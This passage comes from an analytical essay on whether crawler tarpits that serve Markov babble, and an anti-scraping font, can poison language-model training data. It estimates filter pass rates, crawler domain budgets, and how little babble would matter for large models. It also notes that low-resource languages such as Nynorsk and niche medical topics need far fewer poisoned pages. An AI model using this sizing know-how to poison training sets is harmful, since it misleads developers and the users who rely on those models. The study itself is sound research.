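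By these figures, about ten of every 100 pages that FineWeb-Edu would have accepted before the swap would still pass after it. If passages on those ten pages lost their claims at the same rate as passages in general, roughly three to five pages' worth of text would be both accepted and wrong. The true amount could be lower, because the pages that changed least are probably the most likely to pass. The font's makers found that 19.4% of the words on accepted pages asserted nothing true, somewhat less than the 24.5% of words that the font replaces on average, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

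The 100 pages in this example are also more likely to pass than typical FineWeb pages, since FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text. If an owner applied the font to random FineWeb pages, probably fewer than one in a hundred would pass.

According to Fstoppers, Seneda and Abrucio say on the project's GitHub page that they don't claim the text gets through filters easily, and "we do not claim it damages the model that trains on it". Their stated aim, quoted in Ars Technica's *The web's newest weapon against AI scrapers is a font* (2026), is to give publishers "a practical opt-out from unauthorized AI training" and to disrupt the data collected by companies that ignore it. They would like the altered text to enter training sets, but they also count rejection as a success because it keeps the author's writing out.

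The low pass rate is fairly believable because the makers had no reason to understate how much of their text gets through. They had more to gain from a high figure for lost claims, and they ran those tests themselves. Lisickis, whose account is the most detailed, writes for Decodo, a company that sells scraping tools. The press accounts give percentages to a tenth or a hundredth of a point but not the number of pages they are based on.

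Lisickis also reports that the makers ran four graders over the same pages and found almost no agreement among them. If the graders were quality filters, knowing the pass rate for one would be little help in predicting the pass rates for the others.

### The same facts in a different style

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports a larger and better documented test. The test used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, to rewrite each of 100,000 random FineWeb pages as a Wikipedia article. The model's instructions were to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. Any change in a page's score should then reflect its presentation.

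They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia, NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron. All three are built on the same embedding model and rate pages from 0 to 5. The last column of the table gives the share of pages that scored 2 or less before rewriting but reached the usual threshold of 3 afterward.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted |
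|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure for FineWeb-Edu as about 7%, while its main text gives 6%. At a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages. Subject matter didn't explain the effect. The researchers sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas and sampled 20,000 from each, and rewriting raised FineWeb-Edu's average score in every area.

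Their examples suggest that the classifier responded to whether a text read like teaching material. In one, a customer describes a cup of tea with chocolate chips at the bottom. The original scored 0.52, and the rewritten version, which adds a heading and calls the customer "a user", scored 2.76, though it teaches nothing that the original didn't. An invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79 when rewritten. A classroom exercise on binary code, which already read like teaching material, barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

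Part of the increase may be justified, because FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions explicitly include organisation and coherence, and a well-organised page is easier to learn from than a rambling one. But a heading and an impersonal tone seem unlikely to justify raising a tea review's score by more than two points out of five.

To find the source of the problem, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 documents under the same instructions that the FineWeb team gave a language model. Three students rated each document. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model that rated FineWeb-Edu's training examples. The classifier therefore seems to score text too high partly because the ratings it trained on were too high. The researchers picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary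 pages could be smaller.

They also warn that automatic rewriting introduces errors, which makes their percentages approximate. They didn't train a model on the newly admitted pages, so the study can't show whether admitting them does any harm.

### Broken text and fluent text

The classifier's scores seem to depend on content as well as style, although the Wikipedia study alone could suggest that only style matters. ShieldFont changes what the words refer to but keeps the length and structure of each sentence, and the same classifier rejected about nine in ten pages that would otherwise have passed. However, the odd phrasing alone may have lowered the scores.

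The two ShieldFont dictionaries are the best evidence of a trade-off between damaging text and getting it past filters, because the same people built both in the same way. Text from the first was so broken that none of it passed. Text from the second is less broken and a little of it passes, but many of its passages keep their original meaning. The Wikipedia rewrites are at the far end of this trade-off, since they get previously rejected pages accepted but leave little wrong with them. Filters tend to reject text broken enough to be useless and keep only text too fluent to count as babble. A fluent page can still be false, but the risk then is that a model will learn wrong facts, which is a different problem from noise.

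It is uncertain how far this applies to tarpits, because Markov babble distorts text differently. ShieldFont puts words side by side that almost never occur together, such as "beefed microwaving". Markov babble takes its neighbouring words from real text and keeps its source's subject, so FineWeb-Edu's classifier might accept more than one in ten pages of babble made from a textbook, or it might accept none because the pages are incoherent.

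The trade-off might not hold at all for a filter that largely ignores word order, as DCLM's does. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested only embedding-based classifiers, and the pass rate reported for ShieldFont is also for a classifier of that kind. To settle the question, researchers would need to use both kinds of classifier to score ordinary pages and babble generated from those pages.

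## The arithmetic of how much babble would be needed

Without a measured survival rate for Markov babble, the best one can do is assume a rate and work out how many pages a tarpit would have to serve. The noise share of a training set is:

noise share = (pages served × tokens per page × survival rate) / total training tokens

For babble to make up 1% of a dataset the size of FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens, 150 billion tokens of it would have to get through cleaning. That is 300 million pages at 500 tokens each, a fair guess for the length of a default Supercazzola page. Tarpits would have to serve 3 billion pages if one in ten got through, or 30 billion if one in a hundred did. One in a hundred is roughly the best rate to expect for ShieldFont's altered text on random FineWeb pages.

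### What real traps have served

The largest published count comes from *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026), a talk about a website Silvers built for a fictitious company. He put no limits on crawlers and offered them tens of billions of possible addresses. In five months the site answered a billion requests for 969 million different URLs. A program assembles each page from lists of ready-made text rather than generating Markov babble, and it uses the address to pick the passages, so the same address always gives the same page.

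John Levine's site serves babble. He collects text from a set of blogs once a day, counts its four-word sequences and generates sentences from the counts (*AI scrapebot update*, Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2026). His overloaded server handles about 25 requests a second. His figures cover November to mid-March.

The last column of the table assumes 500 tokens a page, one page in ten surviving, and a 15-trillion-token dataset.

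| Site | Crawler | Requests | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silvers | Alibaba's Qwen | 247.6 million | 0.08% |
| Silvers | OpenAI's GPTBot | 150.7 million | 0.05% |
| Silvers | Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 0.02% |
| Levine | Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 48 million | 0.02% |

GPTBot would have had to take 20 times as many pages from Silvers's site as it did to reach 3 billion. At 25 requests a second, Levine's server would need almost four years to serve 3 billion pages to all its visitors combined. Nagy's 30 million requests a day would add up to 3 billion in 100 days, but they come from many crawlers. If one company's crawler made 15% of them, as GPTBot did on Silvers's site, it would need nearly two years to collect 3 billion pages.

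Those times are long but not absurd, and an operator can easily shorten them by making the pages longer. Silvers's site may already serve long pages. At its peak it sent 1.5 gigabits a second in response to about 1,500 requests a second, or 125 kilobytes per page before compression. If a fifth of that was readable text, each page had about 6,000 tokens. The text served to GPTBot would then amount to 6% of a 15-trillion-token dataset before cleaning, or 0.6% if a tenth of it survived. Deduplication should remove more of Silvers's text than of babble generated anew for each page, because his passages recur on many pages.

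### Limits on pages per site

All of this assumes that a crawler keeps coming back. At least one crawler did take a fixed maximum from each site, as the Hacker News participant said. According to Nagel's slides, *Common Crawl* (2023), the archive's crawler limited how many URLs it took from each domain in 2022. It took up to 35 million from the top domains. From a domain that was new to it or ranked below 64 million, it took at most 1,000, from no more than six subdomains.

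The ranking uses harmonic centrality, which is high for a site that other sites can reach through few links. A tarpit on an obscure domain can't raise its rank by linking to itself. In *URL seeds?*, Allison (2024) asked how the crawl now chose its pages, and Nagel replied that the approach was the same apart from minor changes. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), a paper from the Common Crawl Foundation, still lists budgets and centrality thresholds among the settings that determine what the crawler fetches.

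To get 3 billion pages into the 96 snapshots behind FineWeb, a campaign would need about 31,000 obscure domains, each supplying its full 1,000 pages to every snapshot. Longer pages would add more text, but the crawler cuts each page off at one mebibyte. A thousand pages of that size hold about 260 million tokens, so one domain that filled its budget in all 96 snapshots would supply about 0.17% of FineWeb's total before cleaning. Nagel also describes the crawler as obeying robots.txt, so Common Crawl never includes the tarpits that many owners put behind a robots.txt rule to catch only crawlers that ignore it.

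If babble survives cleaning as often as ordinary text, its share of the training set equals its share of the crawled text. If it survives half as often, it must make up about 2% of the crawl to be 1% of the training set. For comparison, Common Crawl reports that blogspot.com had 0.89% of all pages in its last crawl of 2025, wikipedia.org had 0.20%, and no other domain reached 0.1%. A full crawl has no more pages than the number at issue here. Common Crawl announced that its October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion.

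Junk reached that scale in October 2017, when Common Crawl's crawler ran into a cluster of link spam and collected 56 million pages from 70,000 domains, 1.5% of the crawl. Common Crawl then limited subdomains and began to look for such clusters by checking for unimportant domains with unusually many subdomains or outgoing links. A large enough network of sites can therefore get past a crawler once, but its size also makes it conspicuous.

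AI companies don't publish limits for their own crawlers, and judging by the logs, some seem to be very loose. Silvers suspects that many bots treat each subdomain as a separate website, since adding subdomains seemed to bring him more traffic. Levine's original farm gave every page its own domain name, and at one point GPTBot requested 150 of its pages a second, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI training bot crawls worlds lamest content farm 3 million times*. Levine's current site has over 7 billion possible pages. ClaudeBot has made 48 million visits to it, and Googlebot only 648,000.

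Even if a crawler downloads everything it finds, the team training the model may still check the data carefully. Anyone who counts tokens by domain before training would notice an unknown company supplying more text than Wikipedia. A team that spends months on quality filters probably does this count, but outsiders can't confirm it.

### Why an ideal predictor loses little

Suppose the babble gets in anyway. A simple piece of probability theory shows that a perfect learner would hardly suffer.

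Let a be the fraction of training documents that are noise. Let P(x) be the probability of a document x among clean documents, and Q(x) its probability among noise documents. The probability of x in the whole training set is then:

M(x) = (1 − a) × P(x) + a × Q(x)

The predictor with the lowest average loss on this mixture is the one that gives every document exactly the probability M(x). Since a × Q(x) can't be negative, M(x) is at least (1 − a) × P(x). Taking minus the log of both sides gives:

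−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) − ln(1 − a)

The left side is the predictor's total loss over the document's tokens. The first term on the right is the loss of a perfect predictor trained without noise. The noise therefore adds at most −ln(1 − a) to the total loss on a clean document, however long the document is. When the noise share a is 5%, this limit is 0.051 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), or about 0.00005 nats per token in a 1,000-token document.

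| Share of documents that are noise | Most it can add per document | Per token, if the document has 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 nats | 0.00001 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.00005 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0007 |

The added loss is so small because the predictor has to identify the type of document only once. Before the first word of a clean page, it assigns a 5% probability to babble. Suppose each word on the page is five times more likely in real prose than in babble. The noise then adds 0.041 nats to the predictor's loss on the first word, 0.008 on the second and 0.002 on the third. These three words account for 99% of the total added loss, and after them the predictions are almost exactly what they would be if the predictor had been trained without babble.

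Real babble takes longer to recognise, since its first few words may come straight from a book. This delays the added prediction error but doesn't raise its limit, because failing to distinguish babble from prose adds no error while both give the same probabilities for the next word.

For the same reason, an ideal predictor trained on Markov text learns that earlier words don't matter in babble, but doesn't apply this to other text.

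Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, reach a similar conclusion with a different proof, and the losses they measured were also small. In their analysis, below a certain noise share, a model can't improve its average loss by giving up accuracy on clean text to predict the noise better. Unlike the mixture bound, their proof assumes that no opening stretch of noise ever occurs in clean text. That assumption suits strings of random tokens but not Markov babble, which shares many short openings with real prose.

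The bound also assumes that the learner has enough capacity and data to learn both distributions perfectly, and that the noise comes as whole documents. The share a is a fraction of documents, not tokens. If babble pages are half as long as clean ones, 5% of the tokens is about 9.5% of the documents, which doubles the bound to 0.10 nats.

### The cost that remains

Real models have limited capacity and training, and every token of babble uses computation that could have gone to a useful token. If 5% of the tokens are noise, about 5% of the computing bill is wasted, or $5 million on a $100 million run. A company would care about that loss even if it couldn't measure any change in the model.

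A scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, gives an idea of what the lost tokens do to the model itself. The best known is from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla paper. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in how its authors had fitted one version of the formula, and corrected the constants:

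loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2085/D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training data.

With 15 trillion tokens, the third term is 0.0316. If 5% of the tokens count as blank, D falls to 14.25 trillion and the term grows by a factor of 0.95^−0.3658, or about 1.9%, to 0.0322. The loss therefore rises by 0.0006 nats per token, which is 0.03% of the predicted loss of about 1.93 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

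The original constants (410.7 and 0.28 in the third term) give 0.0012, so the correction halves the estimate. Both figures are extrapolations, since the runs behind the fits used far fewer than 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is about 12 times the ideal bound, as one would expect if most of the harm comes from missing text and very little from confusion.

This calculation assumes that babble replaces clean text. If the company instead adds the babble to the same clean text and trains for longer, the third term doesn't change and the company only needs more computation. In both cases, the formula leaves out any harm that babble does beyond taking up space in the training data.

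### Small models and scarce text

One such harm is that a model may use some of its capacity to store the noise. The table behind any one tarpit, such as Supercazzola's for *Frankenstein*, is tiny compared with a model's billions of parameters. But every operator can choose a different source, and Levine's source changes daily. Ru and colleagues mention earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which low-quality data significantly reduced the knowledge a model could hold.

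As a rough estimate, if noise made 5% of a model's parameters useless, the second term of the scaling law would grow by about 1.8%. This would add 0.0015 nats to the loss for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.005 for one with 1.7 billion. The assumption that 5% noise in the training data would take up 5% of the parameters is a guess. Training tends to use capacity where it reduces the loss most, and babble offers little further reduction once a model has learned the generator's table.

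Losing tokens also does more harm to smaller training sets. The middle row below shows the training set size that Penedo and colleagues used to train models with 1.71 billion parameters in many of their tests.

| Training tokens | Added loss if 5% are useless, corrected constants | Original constants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| 28 billion | 0.0060 | 0.0071 |
| 1 billion | 0.020 | 0.018 |

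By the noise-share formula, far less babble is needed when it competes with only a small part of the training set. In 2022, by Nagel's figures, 46.6% of the pages in Common Crawl were in English, but only 0.021% were in Malayalam, a language of southern India, and 0.016% in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. In a crawl of 3 billion pages, that is about 480,000 pages of Nynorsk. If babble survived cleaning as often as the real pages, about 25,000 pages of Nynorsk babble would make up 5% of the pages in that language. Levine's server could send them in 17 minutes. Common Crawl takes at most 1,000 pages from an obscure domain, so the babble would have to be spread over about 25 domains.

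The babble would have to be in Nynorsk, because English babble would not affect the Nynorsk training data. Most of the tarpits described so far seem to generate their text from English books, though Silvers plans to add translations to his site.

Even if half of all Nynorsk documents were babble, an ideal predictor that had learned the language would lose at most 0.69 nats over the whole of a real document. But this assumes unlimited data. A model trained on little real Nynorsk may not have learned the language well enough to distinguish real prose from scrambled prose, and so may carry patterns over from one to the other. However, low-order babble made from good Nynorsk contains real words and mostly real short phrases, which might even help a model that is short of text. Experiments are needed to show how these effects balance out, and results from English may not apply to Nynorsk.

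Specialist subjects have the same weakness. If the web has 10,000 pages on a rare disease, adding 526 surviving pages of babble made from medical articles would make babble 5% of the total. Those pages would keep the disease's name but scramble the information about it, and few correct pages would outweigh them. A backdoor is the extreme case because its trigger may not appear in any clean text, which helps explain why a fixed number of documents can be enough.

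### Babble inside real pages

The other assumption was that noise comes as whole documents. A site owner could instead insert babble into real articles. Quality filters that score a page as a whole would probably let most of it through, because a few odd sentences barely change the page's average score.

Suppose every page on the web is made of n pieces, each with an independent 5% chance of being babble. The chance that a page is entirely clean is 0.95^n, so by the same reasoning, the noise can add at most −n × ln 0.95 to the loss on a clean page. The predictor can no longer tell from the first few words whether the whole page is clean, so it has to allow for babble at the start of every piece.

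| Where babble can begin, in a 1,000-token page | Pieces | Most it can add per token |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the start of the page | 1 | 0.00005 nats |
| At any 100-token paragraph | 10 | 0.0005 |
| At any 20-token sentence | 50 | 0.003 |
| At any token | 1,000 | 0.051 |

The loss in the bottom row is serious, about 85 times the scaling-law estimate for 15 trillion tokens. But these figures apply only if every page is mixed this way. If a tenth of the web's pages contain some babble and the rest contain none, the first bound applies with a = 10%, and the total loss over a clean page rises by at most 0.105 nats, however finely the babble is scattered through the other pages.

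Mixing babble into real articles also raises its share of the training data slowly. A 1,000-token page that is 5% babble contains only 50 tokens of it. To supply 150 billion tokens, 3 billion such pages would have to get into the training data, 20 times as many as if pages of the same length were all babble, and each would need a real article. Visitors would also see the babble unless the site's owner found a way to hide it from them.

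## Training experiments with noise and low-quality text

By the estimates above, a few per cent of babble in the training data should do very little harm to a large model. Those estimates assume that the model can learn to distinguish babble from prose, which only training runs can check. The closest published experiments used random tokens, shuffled sentences and social media posts, and one small student project used babble itself.

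### Random tokens

Ru and colleagues trained copies of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on OpenWebText, an open collection of about 8 billion tokens that imitates the web data OpenAI used for the original. For noise, they drew tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,256. They made about 100 of these tokens more common than the rest because they had found that a few tokens dominated garbled web pages too. The noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data, and they measured each model's loss on clean text it hadn't seen.

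The loss rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. No model collapsed, and longer training kept lowering the loss in all of them. The increase was even smaller when the researchers compared models that had seen equal amounts of clean text, so part of the damage came from seeing less clean text.

The scaling law used earlier underestimates these rises in loss by a factor of about two. Each run processed about 197 billion tokens, or roughly 25 passes through the data. If the clean loss was about 2.9 nats, which is typical for a model of this size on this dataset, the measured rises were about 0.006 and 0.03 nats. The scaling law predicts 0.003 and 0.013 nats for losing 5% and 20% of the tokens. An error of this size is reasonable because the law was fitted to runs on mostly fresh text.

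The results also count against the earlier guess that 5% noise might make 5% of a model's parameters useless. In a model this small, that effect alone would add about 0.013 nats to the loss, more than twice the total measured rise. Random tokens may be a special case, though, because they contain almost nothing for a model to store.

A larger model, with 774 million parameters, did no better. With 5% noise, its loss was 2.92 instead of 2.89 after 50,000 training steps, and 2.83 instead of 2.82 after 100,000. On text from Wikipedia and arXiv, a site for scientific papers, the small models trained with noise had a lower loss than the one trained on clean data. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise may make a model more robust. But they trained only one small model for each kind of data, so the lower loss could also be due to chance differences between runs.

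They then tested whether the models were still useful for sorting text, such as film reviews by sentiment or forum posts by subject. They left each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the numbers the model produced for each text. The table gives the average accuracy on four tasks for a linear classifier, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, and a two-layer classifier, which can combine them in more complicated ways.

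| Noise in pretraining | Linear classifier | Two-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% random | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% random | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% random | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78% | 71.08% |

Random noise made no consistent difference. In the last row, the noise was drawn from a bell curve over the token numbers, so nearly all of it came from about 3,000 neighbouring tokens. A model can soon learn which tokens those are, and this noise raised the loss on clean text less than uniform noise did. Yet accuracy with the linear classifier fell by 1.4 points. The paper presents this as a warning that a model can get worse at tasks without a corresponding rise in its loss. The warning is fair in principle, but the drop disappeared with the two-layer classifier, so the model had probably kept the information in a form that was harder to extract.

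### Why the damage was small, and whether babble is different

The paper's explanation compares what a model gains by learning the noise with what it gives up. Let p_c be the typical probability that a model trained only on clean text gives to the correct token in clean text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose that training on the mixture raises p_n by some small amount and lowers p_c by k times that amount. This trade can't reduce the average loss if the noise share a satisfies:

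a ≤ k × p_n / (p_c + k × p_n)

With a clean loss of 2.9, p_c is about 0.055. For uniform noise, p_n can't exceed about 1/50,256, or 0.00002. At a noise share of 5%, the condition therefore requires a k of at least 145. A k that high is plausible because a model can't do better on uniform noise than spread its guesses evenly over the vocabulary. Ru and colleagues found that k was far above one in their runs, and their proof also puts an upper limit on the damage when the condition fails.

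Two results matched the theory. The loss on the noise fell very slowly during training, as expected if noise contains little to learn. The bell-curve noise, which had a higher p_n, also did less harm to the loss on clean text, as the theory predicted.

Markov babble has a much higher p_n than random tokens because it consists of real phrases, which by itself would make it less harmful. But babble also overlaps with clean text, which the proof assumes noise never does, and the overlap makes it harder to recognise. A token of ordinary prose is typically almost 3,000 times as likely in prose as in uniform noise, so a model needs only a few tokens to distinguish the two. With babble, the model has to detect that the phrases don't fit together, and until it does, what it learned from babble also affects its predictions for prose.

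Ru and colleagues also apply their reasoning to multilingual models. French text is a kind of noise to a model predicting English, yet one model can learn both languages well. This is evidence that models can keep different sorts of text apart, but French and English share far fewer phrases than *Frankenstein* and scrambled *Frankenstein* do.

There is also evidence that poor text can do more harm than random tokens. According to Ru and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li found that low-quality data sometimes reduced stored knowledge by as much as a factor of twenty. The harmlessness of gibberish therefore does not show that babble is harmless.

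### A student test of Markov babble

Theis and Wijesooriya tested babble directly in *Autopoison*, an unreviewed 2025 paper for a course project at Ohio State University. They used Spigot's code to build a Markov model from 10,000 documents in MiniPile, a small public dataset. In each document they poisoned, they replaced the last 20 of every 100 characters with babble. Cutting at fixed positions must often have split words, which a tarpit wouldn't do.

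They then continued training Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about 1.2 billion parameters, on these documents. They used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed by leaving the original model fixed and training a small set of added parameters, here about 0.3% of the model's size. The table shows the loss on ordinary MiniPile text after different numbers of passes through the 10,000 documents. The students didn't report every combination.

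| Documents containing babble | 4 passes | 10 passes | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.341 | 2.427 | 2.580 |
| 2% | 2.341 | not reported | 2.576 |
| 10% | not reported | 2.425 | 2.571 |
| 20% | 2.348 | not reported | 2.566 |
| 50% | 2.365 | 2.435 | 2.563 |

Even in the bottom row, only a tenth of the characters are babble. After 10 passes, poisoning half the documents had raised the loss by 0.008, but after 40 passes, the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one. Theis and Wijesooriya concluded that the amount of babble was only weakly related to the damage, and they couldn't say whether the method worked.

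Memorisation may explain the confusing pattern. In the top row, the clean model got worse with more passes, from 2.341 to 2.580, as models do when they memorise their training documents instead of learning from them. Babble may have slowed the memorising, so the results after 40 passes are weak evidence about pretraining, where a model sees most text only a few times.

The results after four passes are more useful and show a pattern. The loss rose by 0.001 with babble in 2% of the documents, by 0.008 with 20%, and by 0.024, or 1%, with 50%. Another of the students' experiments gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. When they replaced a few documents with conspiracy theories written by a language model, replacing 0.5% of the documents raised the loss by 0.005 more than replacing 3% did. The rise of 0.024 is well above that, so it is probably a real effect, although some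 of it must come from losing the genuine text that the babble replaced.

The perplexities the paper reports can't be right. A loss of 2.43 corresponds to a perplexity of about 11, but the students report values between about 109,000 and 127,000. They calculated perplexity on only 50 documents, which can't explain a gap this large. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so there was probably an error in the calculation. The paper's claim that Spigot's babble raises perplexity rests on these numbers and is therefore unsupported.

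### Models trained on shuffled words

Linguists have tested a more extreme case, in which all of the training text is out of order. For *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in blanks, on books and Wikipedia. They shuffled the words within each sentence for one version. For others they shuffled blocks of two, three or four words. Shuffling blocks of two in the first sentence about the cat and the bird might give:

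> bird and watched the sea the bird the cat watched the

This is more broken than order-one babble, in which every pair of neighbouring words occurs in the source text. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) also describes a version trained on words drawn one at a time in proportion to their frequency in the books, which is a Markov chain of order zero. This may be the closest thing to a full pretraining run on Markov text, though the model fills in blanks rather than generating text.

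Sinha and colleagues measured how well each version predicted missing words. On natural sentences, the version trained on natural text had the lowest perplexity, and the versions trained on shuffled text did much worse. The versions trained on text shuffled in blocks of two, three and four words each did best on text shuffled the same way. Models evidently learn the false word order in their training text, which is the harm that tarpit makers hope for.

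Much of what a model learns about words survives shuffling, however. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested these models on word analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?", and found that shuffling changed the scores only slightly, sometimes for the better. One explanation it mentions is that such tests don't require word order. A model trained only on shuffled text would still be useless as a chatbot, which does require word order. But a crawl with some babble also contains an enormous amount of correctly ordered text, and none of these experiments mixed shuffled and ordered text.

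### Junk posts and "brain rot"

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects from text that makes sense. The researchers continued training four finished chat models on Twitter posts, using two definitions of junk. Under the first, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Under the second, junk posts were those GPT-4o mini classified as sensational or shallow, and comparison posts were those it classified as thoughtful. Each set had 1.22 million tokens. Every model went through its set three times and then had a short period of training in following instructions.

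The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, which the researchers judged the most sensitive of the four models. The science test consists of school questions that the model answers after reasoning step by step. In the long-text test, it must find or combine details in about 4,000 tokens of text. With instruction training but none of the experimental training, the model scored 77.2 on the science test and 93.9 on the long-text test.

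| Share of junk | Science, short popular posts | Long text, short popular posts | Science, shallow posts | Long text, shallow posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Short, popular posts did serious damage when they made up a large share of the training data, but hardly any at 20%. Shallow posts did almost no damage until they made up all of it. The other three models' scores fell less on the science test, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, had a slightly larger drop on long text, from 67.8 to 47.6 with short, popular posts. Qwen3 4B was the least affected, scoring 93.3 on long text after training on only short, popular posts and 94.1 after training on the comparison posts.

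Some of the damage came from the extra training rather than the junk. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text from C4, its science score still fell to 66.6, about half the drop caused by short popular posts. Its long-text score held up much better, at 90.3. Random Twitter posts gave scores of 66.8 and 76.4, so even average tweets made the model much worse with long texts. Length seems to be the main reason, since training on short posts, whatever their popularity, cut the long-text score to 73.2.

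The model also appears to have learned to answer briefly. After training on short popular posts, it gave no reasoning in about three-quarters of its wrong answers on the science test. Ten times as much instruction training afterwards still left it 17 points below its original score. Making each adjustment to the model a tenth as large during training helped more. It shrank the gap in long-text scores between training on junk posts and training on comparison posts from about 19 points to 4.

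These posts are real writing with as varied a vocabulary as the comparison posts, so the study can't show how harmful babble is. Its training setup matters more here, because the models trained only on the tweets in that stage, which came near the end of training. In Llama 3's original pretraining, 1.22 million tokens would have been less than one ten-millionth of the data, which exceeded 15 trillion tokens.

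A company that updates an old model with newly crawled pages falls between these cases. If the update used 10 billion tokens, only 100 million tokens of babble would make up 1% of it. If one in ten pages survived cleaning, that would take 2 million served pages of 500 tokens each, which Levine's server could send in less than a day. Companies can lower the risk by mixing old, clean text into the update, and the table suggests that even a large share of junk does little harm when enough good text accompanies it.

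### Model collapse

Tarpit makers and their supporters usually cite a different line of research. Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous model's output. According to Ru and colleagues, the models first lost information about rare tokens and eventually produced nonsense.

The Markov table for the cat and the bird shows how rare word pairs disappear. "Cat" follows "the" one time in eight. If the program writes a new text in which "the" occurs eight times, the chance that "cat" never follows it is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. A table built from that new text could not produce "the cat", and neither could any later table in the chain. Common pairs are less likely to vanish, so the text becomes less varied with each generation.

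Whether this continues indefinitely depends on what happens to the original data. Suppose researchers estimate an average from n real measurements, and their estimate has a random error with variance v. They then generate n artificial measurements around the estimate, discard the real ones and estimate again. The second estimate contains the first error plus a new one, so its variance is 2v. After G rounds the variance is G × v, which grows without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this kind of repeated training as a random walk, in which the model gradually drifts away from where it began.

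Now suppose they keep everything and pool the real measurements with all the artificial ones. In round g, the new batch is only one part in g of the total, so it adds an error only 1/g as large, with variance v/g². The total variance is:

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = v × π²/6 ≈ 1.64v

The error never grows beyond this, however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named for this result. It builds on work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that models avoid collapse if each generation trains on the original data along with all the generated data. In the analysis in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), training only on generated text always leads to collapse, and even when real text is mixed in, the amount of generated text must be chosen carefully.

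The result most favourable to tarpits is a proof in *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) that training data that is even 1% synthetic can cause collapse. The paper defines synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of real data, which would include babble. Collapse here means that a larger training set eventually stops improving the model, because the error can't fall below a certain floor.

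Their proof concerns regression, where a model fits a formula to numerical data. With very large amounts of data, the error floor is roughly p² × m, where p is the synthetic share and m is the error of a model trained on synthetic data alone. The floor is a ten-thousandth of m when 1% of the data is synthetic, and a four-hundredth when 5% is. This matters to a company that plans to keep scaling up, but it doesn't mean that 1% of bad data ruins a model.

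The proof also does not carry over easily to language models. A straight line gives the simplest illustration of why the floor exists. If the real data have a slope of 2 and 1% of the data have a slope of 3, the best single line has a slope of 2.01, and adding more data in the same proportions will not correct it. In this setting, the inputs look alike in the real and the synthetic data, so they cannot be used to determine which slope applies. In language modeling, the preceding words can often be used to identify the sort of text, which is why the mixture bound allows an ideal predictor to lose so little.

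Babble lies between these cases, since a model can recognise it but takes a little longer. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models partly on machine-written stories, and report that the results agreed with their theory. Those stories are fluent, though, so a model has fewer cues for distinguishing them from real text than it has with babble.

A tarpit also lacks the feedback loop that drives the collapse Shumailov and colleagues described, in which models train on the output of earlier models. Its generator works from a book that a person wrote and doesn't learn from the models trained on its pages, so its babble won't get worse from year to year. A loop could form only if models trained on babble began to produce babble that was then published, and a model that has learned to distinguish babble from ordinary text would produce it only when given babble to continue.

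### The missing experiment

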